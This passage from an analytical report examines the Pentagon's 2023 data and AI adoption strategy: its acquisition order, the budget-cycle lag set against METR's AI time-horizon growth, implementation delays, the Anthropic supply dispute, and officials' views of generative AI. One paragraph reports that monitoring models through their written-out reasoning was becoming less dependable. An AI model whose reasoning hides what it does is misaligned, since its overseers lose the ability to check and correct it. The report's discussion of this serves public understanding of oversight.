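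CDAO prescribed an order for acquiring tools, which it called "adopt-buy-create". A component first looks for a tool that another part of the Department already sponsors. If it finds nothing suitable, it goes to the open market. It builds its own software only for defence-specific missions that existing products can't readily serve, which often need real-time software tied to custom hardware. CDAO expected commercial models to go through testing and accreditation, after which the Department could customise them.

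The order makes sense when products improve slowly, because it stops components from paying twice for the same thing. But it sends people first to what the Department already owns, which can leave them with outdated tools when products improve fast. GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool that CDAO retired in 2026, would have passed the "adopt" test for years while public models were overtaking the kind of language model it used.

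CDAO tried to make buying faster by opening the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace in 2023. Companies describe their products there in short videos, and government buyers can choose among products already judged fit for a contract. Companies made 419 submissions, of which 119 qualified, and the marketplace led to 13 awards.

The components had 60 days, until 1 January 2024, to name a responsible office. CDAO's annual review was the closest the plan came to having a feedback loop for itself.

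### When adaptation can replace prediction

The case for adapting instead of predicting is good, because technology forecasts are often wrong and a plan that depends less on them is sturdier. If in 2021 the Department had listed the AI applications most likely to win wars and organised its spending around them, it might well have left out chat assistants, and its money and staff would have been committed elsewhere when ChatGPT appeared. A department with flexible contracts, competent testers and usable data could have adopted the assistants without having foreseen them.

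The argument has a condition, which is that the response must be faster than the change. If some measure of AI's ability doubles at a steady rate, the amount it grows while an organisation is still responding is

growth during the delay = 2^(L ÷ D)

where L is the length of the delay and D is the doubling time. If a response takes a tenth of a doubling time, AI has improved by about 7 per cent when the response takes effect, and the response still fits. If it takes three doubling times, AI has improved eightfold, and the organisation has responded to a situation that no longer exists.

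A fast response is enough only if users and testers can notice when something is wrong and the organisation can recover from the mistake. Feedback on an error that loses a war comes too late to help. Some decisions, such as ordering a data centre or opening a new career path for programmers, can't wait for feedback. They depend on a forecast of what the Department will need several years later, even if nobody writes that forecast down.

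Planners can guard against this without predicting the future. In RAND's assumption-based planning, they choose signposts, which are events that would indicate that an important assumption was failing. CDAO listed none for the strategy, but one might have been a general-purpose model that beat the Department's own specialised tools without extra training, or an AI agent that could finish a day of skilled work unaided.

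A story that Useful Fiction (2024) produced for CDAO imagines a different kind of failure. It takes the form of a GAO report dated August 2028, in which slow adoption of data, analytics and AI has led to failed programmes and battlefield losses. The causes include poor data management, incompatible infrastructure and a shortage of talent. In terms of the formula, the story is about L. The Department takes too long, and the solution is to carry out the strategy faster.

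### The same argument from a company that expected AGI

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, nine months before the strategy, made much the same case for releasing OpenAI's models gradually. It recommends "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. CDAO also wrote of "a tight feedback loop", but the phrase is common in software, so the similarity does not show that CDAO borrowed anything.

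OpenAI was preparing for AGI, which it defined as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It wanted people and institutions to get used to weaker systems while the stakes were low, and it wanted more than one chance to get things right. An organization can therefore favor adaptation while expecting very large changes, so CDAO's use of the argument is weak evidence about whether its staff expected small ones.

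OpenAI's plan, unlike CDAO's, included a provision for what would happen if the argument stopped working. OpenAI wrote that if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It thought an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It also discussed limiting how fast the most advanced projects increase their computing power, and said that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

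Some of that difference exists because OpenAI decides when to release its own models and can therefore lengthen D as well as shorten L. The Department can delay its own use of a model, but that doesn't stop the models from improving or an adversary from adopting them. For most purposes the Department can only respond faster, so its own delays matter more.

OpenAI later moved further toward a gradualist view of AI progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a company post that presents AGI as a continuous process of small improvements. In the post, OpenAI calls its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 excessive because it treated AGI as a sudden event. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, objected that GPT-2's staged release was itself iterative and suited what people knew at the time.

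By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist doubted that learning was keeping up with AI development. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards. He also reported that one of OpenAI's main ways of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, was becoming less dependable. This matters for the cycle because feedback is useful only while people can tell what a system is doing. Pachocki was writing about the most advanced models, and most of the Department's uses are more routine, but the Department buys its models from the same few companies that develop them, including OpenAI.

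### How far AI moved in one budget cycle

The strategy's promise of "hours or days" applies to software. Money moves more slowly. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the military services put together most of their spending proposals for a given year in the summer of the year before it starts. When the strategy came out on 2 November 2023, their proposals for fiscal 2025 were already under review at the Pentagon. CDAO might have influenced these at the edges, but the first budget that planners could build with the strategy in hand from the beginning was the one for fiscal 2026. That year began on 1 October 2025, about 23 months after publication. (It opened with a government shutdown, because Congress had not passed the spending bills.)

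Hicks acknowledged on launch day that readiness was very hard to project accurately without predictable funding. She was answering a question from DefenseScoop about warnings that the armed forces needed to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has since produced a rough measure of how much AI changes in such a period. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and timed skilled people doing most of them. They gave the same tasks to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model they estimated a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in ten minutes, because the hour is the person's time.

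They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. From the release of the strategy to the start of fiscal 2026 is 699 days, which is almost three and a half doublings:

2^(699 ÷ 207) ≈ 10

While the strategy was being worked into a budget, the length of task that AI could handle grew roughly tenfold. The confidence interval runs from about 7.5 to 18.5 times. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a faster doubling time of 143 days, which gives a factor of about 30.

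| Response | Delay | Growth at 207 days per doubling | Growth at 143 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | 10 days | 3% | 5% |
| New commercial model, under the January 2026 deadline | 30 days | 11% | 16% |
| Annual review of the strategy | 1 year | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| First budget planned with the strategy in hand | 699 days | 10 times | 30 times |

The measured horizons are closer to the faster rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, the best-known model when the strategy appeared. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. GPT-5's horizon is about 34 times as long, and METR listed it almost two months before the end of the budget delay.

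A tenfold or thirtyfold increase in task length does not mean the same increase in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell within this range, so the growth in task length overstates how much the models improved over that part. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

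The measure has other limits. A 50% success rate is too low for most military work, and the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time are four to six times shorter. Unlike much staff work, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Models did worse on messier tasks, though their performance on these improved at a similar pace. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

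For a planner, the tasks the models could do probably mattered more than the multiple. In METR's collection, looking up a simple fact takes a person about a minute, and repairing the input files for a physics simulation takes nine. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks someone could be paid to do on their own take around an hour. The leading models were well below that threshold in late 2023 and had passed it by the start of fiscal 2026. Money budgeted for assistants that look things up would have reached the Department when software could take over whole pieces of work.

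The models' failures had changed too. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that did not work. They found the same problem in two of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model. Safeguards designed to catch this repetition would have missed most of o1's failures.

Newer estimates are higher and less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls guessing that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of around 12 hours, though the forecaster does not take that figure literally because there are so few very long tasks to test on. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. Correcting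 it lowered them by up to 20 per cent, which is about a third of one doubling, or nine to ten weeks of progress at the slower rate, so it hardly affects the comparison with a budget. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

CDAO could not have used these figures in 2023, since Kwa and colleagues published theirs in March 2025. Some responses also didn't have to wait for a budget. The Department could shift existing money, and it began using generative AI before fiscal 2026. The delay mattered most for things that take years to provide, such as computing capacity and trained staff, and the strategy was mainly about these. Martell had said that its purpose was to strengthen the organisation around AI, and the budget cycle is slowest at changing organisations.

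The later leadership directly shortened one delay by setting a 30-day deadline for new models, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes. The 2023 strategy had promised speed but set no such limit. The METR trend implies growth of only about a tenth over 30 days.

### What the Department carried out

On launch day officials told reporters to expect implementation guidance within a few months. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) called the implementation plan overdue and said it was still a draft in June 2024. CDAO replied that it had emailed its guidance to data leaders across the Department in March and was already following it. CDAO argued that the guidance did not need a separate signature because Hicks had signed the strategy. (CDAO's letter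 dates the email to March 2023, but that is months before the strategy came out, so GAO's date of March 2024 must be right.) CDAO then gave the auditors a finished version, and they closed the recommendation.

CDAO has the stronger argument on substance. A working group with people from 44 defence organisations met on 28 March and 16 May 2024 and drew up a work plan for measuring whether the strategy was changing anything. Circulating a draft and acting on it was at least consistent with the office's own advice to release early versions and revise them often. But the auditors had a point about authority. CDAO and the Department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was in charge of it, and an emailed draft would not settle that.

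GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented after finding that the guidance described one process for reviewing the strategy each year and another for developing and reassessing performance indicators. Its update mentions no completed reviews or indicator results. The DoD Inspector General expected the working group to report to senior leaders at the end of fiscal 2024 and each year after. Even if those reports led CDAO to revise its assumptions about AI, it did not publish a revised strategy before the secretary issued a new one in January 2026.

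The rules assigning responsibilities took longest. Hicks wanted a charter for CDAO by 1 June 2022, but the Department did not publish it until November 2024, a few days after the inspector general's report. An official of the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the audit had helped to get the charter finished. A companion document on the components' roles was still unfinished in August 2026, when officials told GAO that they expected to complete it by April 2027, more than five years after CDAO began work. The auditors had also found over 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organisations CDAO had replaced, and the drafts then in preparation would deal with six of them.

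The Department's own reorganisation caused part of this delay. When it moved CDAO under the research and engineering office in August 2025, it had to rewrite a nine-month-old charter. Andrew Mapes of CDAO told Federal News Network in 2026 that the move had let his office work much faster.

Unfinished Department-wide rules have held up the services' own guidance on buying AI. In June 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that the Department issue guidance on acquiring AI and that each service then issue its own. Nearly two years later, GAO considered the Department-wide recommendation only partially addressed. CDAO had drafted an appendix to the strategy to help with acquisition decisions, but it was still under internal review in May 2025. Although CDAO had told components to act for themselves, the Army, Navy and Air Force had all tied their guidance to CDAO's. Some Navy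 commands had grown tired of waiting and begun to draft their own policy.

Even so, the experiments continued, and components bought and used AI without the missing documents. The Department's fast loop, in which teams revise tools, mostly worked as CDAO had described it. Each step of the slow loop, in which leaders revise the plan, took one to several years, and it was through this loop that leaders would have had to notice if AI was becoming something other than a better tool.

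### A supplier with conditions

"Adopt-buy-create" also treats a commercial model as a product that the Department buys, tests and then adapts as it likes. A 2026 dispute with Anthropic called this into question. Anthropic sought assurances that the Department would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The January 2026 strategy had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, Defense One (2026) reported. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was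 itself a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The dispute concerned a supplier that keeps some control after the sale. CDAO had foreseen that the Department might become too dependent on one vendor and had asked for contracts that avoid lock-in, but it had not provided for a vendor that would refuse certain uses.

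## Does the text treat AI as a tool for existing missions, or leave room for general capability?

CDAO's Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy treats AI as a tool to help people do their existing jobs. A few passages are broad enough to cover a far more general technology, but none gives instructions for what to do if one arrives.

To make that judgement testable, suppose that in 2026 a company began selling an AI system that could do most of the desk work in a military headquarters, on any subject, without an expert adapting it to each job. CDAO denied this possibility wherever it made a claim that such a system would prove false. It allowed for the possibility wherever its instructions would lead the Department to respond, for instance by halting a purchase, calling a review or changing who approves a decision. It ignored the possibility wherever the text would stay true and the Department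 would act as before. Allowing for the possibility and ignoring it are easy to confuse, because a vague enough plan is compatible with almost any future.

### A search for the missing words

The table compares the strategy with the AI Strategy that the Department of Defense adopted in 2018, whose public text is a summary.

| Term | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "generative" | 0 | 0 |
| "language model" | 0 | 0 |
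| "general intelligence" | 0 | 0 |
| "machine learning" | 1 | 0 |
| "autonomous", including "semi-autonomous" | 5 | 0 |
| Any AI capability forecast with a date | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 counts cover the main text, captions, footnotes and appendix, but not the labels inside the three figures, which are unlikely to affect the results. One figure shows the adoption cycle, and another compares how common an outcome is with how hard it is to implement. The third shows the hierarchy of needs, whose five parts the Department of Defense listed in the announcement without naming any AI technique. The strategy uses the term "foundational models" once, but it refers to analytics, so it does not count as a mention of general-purpose models.

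The Department was still interested in autonomy, even though the strategy never uses the word "autonomous". It had revised its directive on autonomous weapons that January, and DefenseScoop reported that Hicks said at the launch she hoped the strategy would help Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Department dealt with autonomy in other documents, such as a 2022 roadmap with "Autonomy" in its title, which is one of seven documents listed in the strategy's first footnote. None of the seven titles mentions general-purpose models or AGI, so the strategy's omission of those subjects is harder to explain in the same way.

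The strategy never uses the term "machine learning," which makes the absence of "generative" a little less significant. Machine learning is the method behind most modern AI, and it was Martell's field. Its omission suggests that CDAO staff may have been avoiding the names of techniques altogether.

### Hicks's claim about generative AI

At the launch, Hicks told reporters that the strategy included updates to account for generative AI. Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023) opens by describing a strategy that accounts for "generative AI tools like large language models", and Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* quotes her sentence in full. Neither article cites a passage containing such an update, and the published strategy has no update that names generative AI.

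Hicks may have meant that the strategy's general provisions would cover generative AI. CDAO wanted vendors to compete on the performance of their models, and it expected the Department to test commercial models and then customise them. A language model could go through that process, but so could a program that predicts engine failures. These provisions are therefore hardly an update for generative AI. She may also have been thinking of the Department's wider response. When she turned to language models in the same briefing, she talked about Task Force Lima, which the Department had set up in August, after clearing the strategy's text.

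Martell's reason for not building a central AI pipeline fits the second explanation better. According to Breaking Defense, he said that every major vendor was selling one by 2022. That was a change in the infrastructure for building and running models, and it was largely complete before ChatGPT came out. The strategy's references to new commercial platforms and services support his account.

Hicks's claim is therefore good evidence that by November the Department wanted people to see the strategy as covering generative AI, but it does little to establish what CDAO had written in June.

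### AI in the service of people's decisions

The Department of Defense justified adopting AI by its benefits to staff. Adoption would keep leaders better informed and make fuller use of "the decision-making power of our people". Better tools would make business operations more efficient and commanders more effective. In the foreword, Hicks wrote that the Department had been investing in AI for over 60 years, which presents AI as a familiar technology that was becoming easier to obtain.

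CDAO wanted the money to go to operational problems identified in the 2022 National Defense Strategy and to "validated gaps", meaning shortfalls in the force's capabilities that the Department has already confirmed. This is a sensible protection against buying tools that nobody needs, but it works less well for a technology with many uses, because officials have to recognise a need before they can validate it. Before ChatGPT, one office might have reported a shortage of translators, another a shortage of programmers and a third a backlog of unread reports. Handling each gap separately could have led to three purchases, and no office would have had a reason to ask for a single system that helped with all of them.

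The suggestion that a user could start with a dashboard while waiting for a decision-support model also assumes that simple tools arrive sooner than advanced ones. That is usually true when a team has to build each tool, but less true when an employee can ask a general-purpose model a complicated question as soon as the Department buys access to it.

CDAO's workforce plans follow the same pattern. It wanted to take people who knew their field and had basic digital skills and retrain them as data architects, data stewards and user experience designers, all jobs that help to build and maintain tools for others. CDAO did not discuss which existing jobs AI might take over, or whether the Department would need fewer analysts and more people to check a machine's work.

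CDAO named the risks of a useful but imperfect product. AI might reproduce bias, intrude on privacy and civil liberties, or introduce technical weaknesses into networks. Adversaries might steal it, and competitors would field their own. In the appendix, CDAO asked whether users could interpret data without flawed assumptions that might prove fatal, but that question is about whether the data can be trusted. CDAO did not consider anywhere in the strategy a system that takes a harmful step its users did not intend, or one whose work is too difficult for them to check.

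CDAO wrote that "humans and machines will work together" in employing data, analytics and AI. It offered this as a reason for designing products around their users, so it probably meant only that people would operate them. The sentence is harder to classify, though, because taken literally it means that machines will help decide how to use AI.

Officials' remarks and a guide they commissioned also suggest that the Pentagon saw AI as a tool for existing missions. Hicks said at the launch that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, the Department of Defense reported. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a guide that expands on the hierarchy of needs, states that AI should enhance human decision-making.

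*Defense Data* (Singer and Cole, 2023), a fictional GAO report from 2028 that CDAO commissioned, gives a fuller picture of the AI that CDAO had in mind. In the story, managers have been reluctant to share maintenance data, so planners in the Pacific work with outdated figures for how many strike aircraft can fly. Mislabelled data skews the output of machine-learning models. The Department is 18 to 24 months behind private companies in getting tools into use, but it is still level with its adversaries in AI or slightly ahead. The story includes no language models, and its AI does nothing that would have surprised a reader in 2023.

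CDAO said the stories were "not predictions". Singer and Cole were writing fiction to a client's brief, and a story meant to make people care about data has to be about a failure of data. But CDAO described the stories as illustrating the strategy's expectations as well as its intent, and it accepted a depiction of 2028 in which AI had hardly changed.

These passages show what CDAO wanted AI for, but not necessarily what it thought AI could do. The tool language is partly a policy about who should be in charge, which people can support whatever they expect of the technology. An official who expects machines to out-think commanders may insist even more strongly that commanders make the decisions. The passages on money, staff and risk are better evidence of CDAO's expectations, because someone expecting general capability would have had the most reason to change those plans.

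### Where the text is looser

Four passages could accommodate general capability. In the best known, CDAO admitted that the technologies' "nonlinear evolution" made resource planning difficult, then instructed the components to find ways of funding AI that gave leaders "maximum flexibility". That flexibility would help with almost any surprise, including the arrival of general capability, but it would help just as much with a cheaper camera or a cancelled contract.

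CDAO also expected data, analytics and AI to become "nearly ubiquitous" in the Department's systems and activities. This is a prediction about how widely they would be used, and a tool can be used almost everywhere without having general capability, as spreadsheets are in offices.

The prediction about computing looks stronger, since CDAO expected demand to "grow exponentially as adoption scales". The cause it gave was adoption, which is only one part of the total:

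computing demand = people using AI × tasks per person × computing per task

In an invented example, 100,000 people each ask an AI ten questions a day, and each question takes one unit of computing, so daily demand is 1 million units. With ten times as many people, it is 10 million. If each of those million people also gives the AI one long task a day that takes 1,000 units, demand rises to about 1 billion. More capable AI mainly increases the number of tasks each person gives it and the computing each task takes. Growth from new users alone has to slow once everyone has the tools. A planner who considered only adoption would have bought far too little computing for general capability, though one who took the word "exponentially" seriously might have bought enough by luck.

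The strategy leaves the most room for general capability in its foreword, where Hicks wrote that better tools would "create opportunities to employ novel operational concepts", meaning new ways of fighting. In *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a memo to the president and Congress, the Special Competitive Studies Project compared AI with the telegraph, the steam engine and the railway, all tools that changed how countries fought. Calling AI a tool therefore does not imply that its effects will be small. But Hicks described people using better tools to find new methods, and did not suggest that the tools might devise the methods or that the Department's missions might change.

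### What the 2018 strategy had said about AI

The 2023 strategy does not define AI, though its predecessors did. In 2018 the Department of Defense defined it as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and gave as examples recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and taking action. This definition sets no upper limit on capability, so it covers both a program that reads licence plates and a system that could do every task on the list as well as a person.

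The 2018 strategy was broader in other ways. It committed the Department to "both near- and long-term AI safety" and to research on AI with less unexpected behaviour, and it raised the problem of "emergent effects" when two or more systems interact. A box on research described a campaign by DARPA, the Department's long-range research agency, aimed at "transforming computers from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". This is the closest either strategy comes to describing a move from narrow to general AI, though it gives no date. The 2023 strategy used the phrase "AI safety" once, to describe the subject of the 2018 strategy.

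But the older text also set firmer limits. The Department of Defense promised to use AI "to empower, not replace, those who serve". It expected automation to take over manual, repetitive data work and free people for "higher-level reasoning and judgment", where the human role remained critical. This assumes that machines would take over the drudgery first while people kept doing the thinking. The system imagined for 2026 would contradict the suggestion that AI could not do the reasoning, but the human role could still be critical because someone has to answer for the decision.

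In 2018 the Department thought the most transformative capabilities would probably come from experiments by military users, far from central offices and laboratories. By 2023 Hicks was telling reporters that much of the innovation was happening outside the government, and that the Department's task was to adopt it.

CDAO thus dropped both the 2018 text's longer view and its clearest limit on AI. One likely reason is that the Department had divided the work in 2018, with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center concentrating on near-term execution while DARPA and the Department's laboratories handled longer-term research. CDAO inherited the Center's role, so it naturally wrote a plan for getting tools into use. But that plan replaced the AI strategy for the whole Department, including the 2018 commitment to long-term safety, and the new text contains no equivalent commitment.

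### Would anything have changed in 2026?

The table applies the test to the main passages.

| What CDAO wrote | What the new system would have changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports people's decisions | Nothing; staff would get better advice | Ignored |
| Five outcomes define decision advantage | Nothing; the outcomes would stay the same | Ignored |
| Money goes to known problems and "validated gaps" | Nothing, until officials confirmed a need for the system | Ignored, with a risk of delay |
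| Risks include bias, privacy, theft and technical weakness | Nothing; staff would check for the same risks | Ignored |
| Scarce experts limit the customising of AI | The limit would matter much less | Closest to denied |
| Funding should be as flexible as possible | Money might move sooner, but nobody would have to move it | Ignored, but helpful |
| Demand for computing will grow exponentially | The Department might have spare capacity | Ignored, but helpful |
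| Better tools allow new ways of fighting | Users might find some | Ignored, but helpful |
| CDAO reviews the strategy every year | CDAO could raise the subject, but would not have to | Ignored, but helpful |

CDAO never explicitly ruled out general capability. Even the line about scarce experts describes only 2023, not later years. But no row in the table allows for general capability either. The helpful passages would have let the Department react faster once somebody had noticed the change and decided that it mattered, but CDAO did not assign anyone to watch for it.

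A defender of CDAO could object, with some justification, that few government documents of the time would have done better. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argued in its memo that the Department should prepare for models up to and including "artificial general intelligence and superintelligence". SCSP's *Fact Sheet* (2023) dates the memo to September, three months after the Department cleared its own text. The memo recommended three steps: a unit for experimenting with AI models, a platform to break users' requests into tasks and carry them out with existing software, and generative models adapted to defence.

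All three would have been worth taking for the models of 2023, even if AGI never arrived. SCSP thought the technology's most promising use at the time was as a "cognitive co-pilot", which is another tool. Its platform came close to allowing for general capability, because the AI would sometimes complete tasks on its own and the Department would keep updating it as models grew more powerful. The memo also recommended that all military personnel learn to work with language models as a basic skill, whereas CDAO had planned to train data stewards. So a defence policy group could discuss AGI openly in 2023 without having a plan for it.

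The 2023 strategy did not assign anyone to watch for general capability and prepare rules for it, but Congress later did. Section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to Lawfare, the committee must forecast how AI will develop and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* lists among the committee's duties writing policies for systems that approach AGI, analysing the course of technologies such as AI agents, and assessing what adversaries can do.

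The timetable is still slow for this case. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet quarterly, and a report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. If a general system had gone on sale early in 2026, the Department could have been using it for most of a year before Congress saw a plan.

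## What did defence officials believe about generative AI, and how did policy change?

CDAO left generative AI out of the strategy, but its head, Craig Martell, talked about it in public throughout 2023. He distrusted language models, while other officials were eager to use them. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks set up a task force to work out where the Department could use the models safely. Three years later, more than half of the Department's roughly three million people had tried a language model on the Department's own platform. By then the models had improved greatly, and the Department's leadership had changed.

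### Reliability and generality

People who doubt language models may doubt their generality, which is the range of jobs one system can do, or their reliability, which is how often a system does a given job correctly. A pocket calculator is reliable but narrow. GPT-4 in 2023 was closer to the reverse, because it could do a wide range of jobs but invented facts.

Poor reliability can rule out a very general system for serious work. Suppose a model gets each fact in a briefing right with probability p, and its errors are independent. For a briefing with n facts,

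P(no errors) = p^n

If a model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each fact right, about 36 per cent of its 20-fact briefings will be free of mistakes. At 99 per cent, about 82 per cent will be. A commander could reasonably refuse the first model and accept the second, although both cover the same subjects.

An official who doubts only the reliability of generative AI may change their mind when the next model comes out, but one who doubts its generality expects that model to also need adapting to each job, and will keep spending on labelled data and specialists.

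### Martell's three remarks

"I'm scared to death," Martell said of generative AI at a conference in Baltimore in May 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’* (2023). He said ChatGPT wrote so fluently that people believed it even when it was wrong, which made it a "perfect tool for disinformation", and that the Department had no tools to detect such material. He also worried that the Department's staff would trust the model before its makers had built proper safeguards or given users a way to check its answers.

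Martell mostly doubted that the models were reliable, but he also feared misuse. That fear implies that ChatGPT could write well, since a system that wrote badly would be of little use to a propagandist. He did say the models didn't understand context, which is a claim about their limits, but he made it to explain their mistakes.

He went further in a November 2023 Associated Press interview that Newsday carried. "All AI is, really, is counting the past to predict the future," he said, and he did not think the modern wave of AI was any different.

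Some older language models did literally count. They estimated the chance of the next word as

P(next word, given the previous word) = times the pair occurs ÷ times the previous word occurs

If "armoured" appears 1,000 times in a collection of army reports and "vehicle" follows it 300 times, a model based on word-pair counts gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.3 as the next word. In its simplest form, the model gives a pair that doesn't appear in the reports a probability of zero. A large language model also learns by predicting words, but it doesn't use a table of word pairs. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve, and the trained model can continue sentences that nobody has written before.

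Martell's remark was loosely true as a description of how models learn, but it does not imply a limit on what they can do. Predicting the next line of a worked solution may require working out the solution. GPT-4's exam results were already some evidence that prediction could involve more than repetition.

Martell, though, gave a reason to treat the new systems like the old ones. In the same interview he called AI a set of technologies that the Department applies case by case, testing each time whether they work. In September he had similarly told Congress that AI was driven by separate use cases. These remarks are the clearest sign that he doubted the new systems' generality as well as their reliability.

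He gave the example of his own car, where he used the adaptive cruise control because he trusted it but didn't use the lane-keeping because he thought it was terrible. He said the military trains with a technology until it has "justified confidence" in it. That is good advice for language models too, because an office may find that a model drafts letters well but cites regulations badly. Since the same model does both jobs, a new release can change how well it does each, and the office has to test both again.

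Martell made the third remark on 22 March 2024, shortly before he left the Pentagon. He told a House subcommittee that AI "is neither a panacea nor is it a Pandora's box", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He was tired of companies pitching AI as "magic", a single technology that would win a war for whichever side had it. An official who expected machines to match people at most mental work within a few years would have found it hard to make this claim about AI's consequences. But Martell was talking about products companies were trying to sell him in 2024, and the newspaper reported that he was still optimistic about what AI might eventually do.

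### Hicks's verdict and the enthusiasts

Hicks gave the Department's official judgment when she launched the strategy on 2 November 2023. Breaking Defense reported her saying that most commercial systems built on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". Systems had to comply before they could be used operationally. The five principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

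In the same briefing, she said the Department had found "over 180 instances" where AI could help, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden executive order* (2023). These instances ranged from analysing battlefield assessments to summarising data, some of it classified. Martell had more than 160 uses under study when he spoke to the Associated Press. By mid-December his technology chief, William Streilein, counted nearly 200, according to the Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023). The three figures are probably successive counts of one growing list.

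Hicks's two statements are consistent if she believed the models were general but doubted their reliability. The list of 180 possible uses suggests that she did not think the technology was narrow. According to ExecutiveGov, she also told reporters that the Department had been experimenting with generative AI before ChatGPT came out, and that some units had built their own models and were testing them under human supervision.

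However, better models could not have met all of her conditions. A more accurate model is more reliable, but it is traceable only if the Department's staff understand how its makers built it and what data they used. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores without describing its training data in any detail, so a more accurate GPT-4 would have been just as hard to trace.

Some officials were much keener. The day before Martell's remark in Baltimore, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, opened his speech at the same conference with an AI-generated clone of his voice. He thought generative AI was one of the most disruptive technologies "in a very long, long time". When reporters asked him about Martell's fears, he said he wasn't scared. His chief technology officer, Stephen Wallace, wanted to use generative AI to draft contracts and label data, because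 the agency couldn't "people our way out of problems".

These officials and Martell disagreed less than it sounds. Wallace's examples were mostly back-office work whose output a person could correct, and Martell later named similar tasks as possibly low-risk. They disagreed more about how urgent it was to start.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who led the Pentagon's policy work on new military technology, took a broader view. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event on 9 January, he calls AI "a general purpose technology", like electricity or the combustion engine. Engines are used across the economy, but engineers still have to build them into each truck and pump. AI could be a general-purpose technology in this sense even if every model were task-specific, so the term differs from "general-purpose model". Horowitz's first example was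 sorting files for Army promotion boards.

He also said that CDAO was in charge of speeding up adoption, while his own policy office took the lead on what the Department wanted AI for. This division of work may be another reason CDAO's strategy contained so little about what AI might become.

In October 2024 Colonel Isaac Faber, who directed the Army's AI integration centre, went as far as describing AGI. He defined AI as a field whose researchers were trying to build "a general purpose thinking machine". The Washington Times (2024) presented this as the Army's own aim, but in the words it quotes, Faber attributed it to the researchers. He said the Department was interested in the useful things they made along the way.

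### Task Force Lima

Hicks founded Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, about six weeks after the Department cleared the strategy's text. In her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she wrote that language models could produce content with a level of detail and apparent coherence that once required a human author, and that the technology had "the potential to be transformative". Hicks also signed the strategy's foreword, which contains no claim this specific about any kind of AI.

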